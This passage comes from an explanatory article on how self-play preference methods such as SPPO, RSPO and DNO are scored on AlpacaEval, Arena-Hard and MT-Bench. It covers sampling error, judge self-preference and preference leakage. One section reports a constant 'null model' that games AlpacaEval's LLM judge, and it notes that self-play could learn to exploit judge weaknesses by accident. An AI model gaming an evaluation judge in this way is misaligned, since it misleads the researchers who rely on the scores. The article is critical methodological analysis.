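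| S-SPPO and SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 47.46 and 44.79 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| RSPO and SPPO, Gemma 2 | 51.83 and 50.54 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| INPO with and without the pull | 42.6 and 41.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The gains over the starting models and INPO's lead over SPPO are well beyond sampling error, but most differences between variants of one method are not.

AlpacaEval's software reports a standard error for the LC win rate, but Tsai and colleagues point out that this figure measures the fit of the regression, not sampling error. It is at most 0.26 points in their evaluations, much smaller than the sampling error. Treating it as sampling error would make almost every gap in the table appear significant.

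Treating the two scores as independent is too strict, because both models answer the same prompts. If they tend to win and lose on the same ones, part of the luck cancels. With a correlation of $\rho$ between their results across prompts, the standard error of the difference becomes

$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two separate errors. At $\rho = 0.5$, the gap between 28.53% and 35.44% grows from 3.0 to 4.2 standard errors. The gap between 50.54% and 51.83% grows only from 0.5 to 0.7, and $\rho$ would have to exceed 0.93 for it to pass the 5% test. The benchmark's software, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval*, saves every judgement, so a paired comparison would cost a developer nothing extra. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do one.

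Variation between training runs, by contrast, adds uncertainty. The standard errors above describe two fixed models, but the papers make claims about methods, and another run of the same method would produce a different model. Nobody has measured this variation properly for SPPO or RSPO. If each method's score had a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the standard error of the 6.9-point gap would rise to 3.7, and the gap would be 1.9 standard errors.

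Selection also inflates the 35.44%, which is the best score among several penalties that Tang and colleagues tried on AlpacaEval itself. If five equally good variants each had an independent error of 1.6 points, the best score would be about 1.9 points too high on average. The real effect would be smaller because the variants share prompts. Tang and colleagues took SPPO's 28.53% from the original paper, but they also reported 29.17%, the best of nine iterations from their own SPPO run. That score benefits from selection in a similar way, and it is 6.3 points below the 35.44%.

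RSPO probably raises the AlpacaEval score on Mistral-7B, but the gain could be anywhere from about two points to more than ten. The result on Gemma 2 is compatible with a small gain, no effect or a small loss.

### A fixed answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo

Even a win rate with little sampling error is misleading if the judge rewards the wrong thing. In 2025 Zheng and colleagues showed that a null model, which gives the same answer to every prompt, can reach a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 86.5%. According to Klu, the null model has the highest score in the official results. The best ordinary model or combination of models scored 78.54%.

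No single text can be a good answer to 805 different requests, so this score comes entirely from a failure of the judge, which length control did not prevent. The result does not show that SPPO or any similar method exploits the benchmark, because Zheng and colleagues set out to fool AlpacaEval's judge, while most self-play runs never use it during training. A null model is also easy to detect by reading a few of its answers.

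Subtler exploitation of the judge would be harder to notice, and self-play could produce it by accident if the training judge and the benchmark's judge share a weakness. A high LC win rate is evidence that GPT-4 Turbo tends to pick the model's answers over the baseline's, but determining whether they are better requires human ratings or a test with known answers.

### Judges that favour their own students

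A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

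If a student wins a share $w$ of its comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and a share $v$ when the other student's teacher is, its leakage score is

$$\frac{w - v}{w + v},$$

and the published figure is the average for the two students. A student that wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other has a score of 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score over both benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The last figure does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial judges. If both rate the same style highly, their verdicts on the students will agree and the score will be zero, even if both verdicts are wrong. A judge from another company may therefore not be an independent check.

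The bias weakens as the teacher and judge become less closely related. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when the judge was from an older series by the same company.

The comparison of training methods matters more for self-play. In one experiment, researchers first trained the students on human-written answers, then sampled two answers per prompt, had the teacher choose between them, and trained the students on those choices with DPO. This is close to one round of self-play with a judge, and the leakage score was only 5.2%, or 2.7% on AlpacaEval alone. Training on a teacher's answers evidently passes on much more of its preferences than training on its choices. DNO is therefore more exposed to leakage than SPPO or INPO, because it trains on GPT-4 models' answers as well as their ratings. Nobody has tested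 how leakage builds up over several rounds.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges recognised their own students' answers with only 30% to 53% accuracy, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified which one had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the GPT-Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

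Li, Sun and colleagues also tried to correct a GPT-4 judge on pairs that people had rated. The judge wrongly favoured its student 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. Changing the judge's prompt did not help (18.3), nor did paraphrasing the answers (18.7). Adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3.

### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

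Two papers can both report an "AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate" but measure different things. The choice of judge alone can change a score more than most methods do. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Score of Claude 3 Opus | Score of Mistral Large | Score of GPT-4-0613 | Score of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
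| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but Mistral Large's score ranges from 28.2% to 45.5% depending on the judge. Part of that gap comes from self-preference and part from leniency, since Mistral Large gave every model a higher score than the other judges did. Scores in the self-play literature also depend on the judge. The two annotators in the S-SPPO experiments scored the same SPPO model six points apart.

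The baseline matters as much. Tsai and colleagues tested their best Llama model against two baselines, with GPT-4o as the judge both times. Its LC win rate was 45.32% against GPT-4o and 70.18% against GPT-4-0613. Changing the baseline can also reverse a ranking. After one iteration, DNO had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO against GPT-4o (39.01% vs. 37.02%) but a lower one against GPT-4-0613 (61.44% vs. 66.40%). Dubois and colleagues suggest using the fitted regression to predict win rates against any baseline on the leaderboard. This works only if each model's strength carries over from one opponent to another, which is the assumption that preference games were meant to avoid.

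The settings used to generate answers also differ between papers. *RainbowPO*, a 2024 paper on combining improvements to DPO, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1 for every model, while Tsai and colleagues used a temperature of 0.001. Both settings produce nearly deterministic answers, because a top-p of 0.1 keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 10% of the probability, which is usually a single token. Without that limit, a temperature of 0.7 would produce more varied answers, making it a different test.

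The same trained model can get different scores. Tang and colleagues got their Arena-Hard score for SPPO by retesting the model Wu and colleagues had released, so the four-point gap between the two reported scores came entirely from the evaluation.

Papers also use different rules to choose the final model, as Wu and colleagues and Chen, Zhu and colleagues do, which makes their scores harder to compare. Choosing by PairRM's ratings is fair if every method is treated the same way, but choosing a checkpoint or learning rate by its AlpacaEval score tunes the method on the test.

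The training data can also bring a model closer to the benchmark judge's preferences. UltraFeedback's original ratings came from GPT-4, which is closely related to AlpacaEval's judge, so even plain DPO on the dataset's ready-made pairs trains a model toward similar preferences. Direct overlap between the prompts is a smaller worry. Tsai and colleagues searched the UltraFeedback data for exact copies of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, but not near-copies, and found 13. If training had turned all 13 from certain losses into certain wins, the raw win rate would have risen by 1.6 points.

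For these reasons, a comparison within one paper is much stronger evidence than a comparison between papers, as long as the researchers reran the older method themselves and tuned it with similar care.

### What the other benchmarks measure

Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts users had typed into Chatbot Arena. They grouped the prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each one on seven qualities such as specificity and complexity, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The selected prompts lean towards technical problem-solving, whereas AlpacaEval's instructions are simpler. The judge writes its own solution first, then compares the evaluated model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers.

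Li, Chiang and colleagues used the same 20 leading models to compare both benchmarks with MT-Bench, whose judge grades each answer on its own. "Separated pairs" in the table are pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, with two turns each |
| Separated pairs | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |
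| Rank correlation with human votes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| The same, with votes adjusted for style | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

MT-Bench could not reliably separate most pairs of models, even though the models came from different companies, so a difference of a tenth of a point between two SPPO iterates is close to meaningless. Arena-Hard does best in every row, although its developers ran the comparison and its prompts come from the same site as the human votes.

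Arena-Hard's standard score does not correct for answer length. When Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They then added answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists to the scoring model, much as Dubois and colleagues had done for length. With this style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the normal one 41.7. If self-play has made a model's answers longer, its gain on Arena-Hard may be partly a length effect unless the paper applied this correction.

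AlpacaEval's default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's reduced this bias and raised the correlation with human votes from 0.93 to 0.97.

Tests that need no judge, such as GSM8K, MMLU and IFEval, can detect damage that doesn't show up in a win rate. In the SPPO paper's iterative DPO run, for example, the GSM8K score fell while the LC win rate rose. But these tests don't measure whether an essay is well organised or advice is useful.

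Papers on the two families of self-play methods report different tests mainly because the methods have different goals. SPIN and its successors train a model to reproduce a dataset, often starting from a model with little or no preference training, so their developers test whether general abilities improve. SPPO, INPO and DNO train for a higher win rate, so a benchmark that reports a win rate is the obvious test. The difference persists because, by convention, each new method has to be compared with its predecessor on the predecessor's benchmarks.

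Even when methods are tested on the same benchmark, their starting models usually differ. On MT-Bench, SPIN raised its model's score from 5.94 to 6.78, while SPPO raised its model's score from 7.51 to 7.59. Rosset and colleagues provide a rare exception, comparing SPIN with DNO using the same starting model and benchmarks.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

AlpacaEval still works but receives little maintenance. Klu reports that the official leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024. In August 2025 the maintainers at Tatsu Lab, a Stanford research group, added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones. They warn in the documentation that the instructions may not represent advanced uses and that judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

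The leaderboard had stopped being a good guide to general ability before its updates ended. In the final version, a tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has an LC win rate of 76.73%, while GPT-4o had scored 57.5% in a July 2024 snapshot. The Gemma entry is an unverified community submission, but the 19-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. The small model is unlikely to have been that much more useful than GPT-4o, so the gap more probably reflects how closely training had fitted the small model to this kind of judge.

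Self-play researchers still use AlpacaEval. The RSPO and S-SPPO papers, both from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, report AlpacaEval scores in their abstracts. Klu recommends Arena-Hard and the human votes on Arena as better-maintained alternatives. Developers of released models also rely on instruction-following tests that a program can check, as in the IFEval results for Apertus 1.5. Scores on these alternatives can't be compared with the old AlpacaEval scores. To find out whether a new method beats SPPO, which scored 28.53%, a researcher has to run AlpacaEval with the original judge and baseline, or retrain SPPO and test both methods on a newer benchmark.
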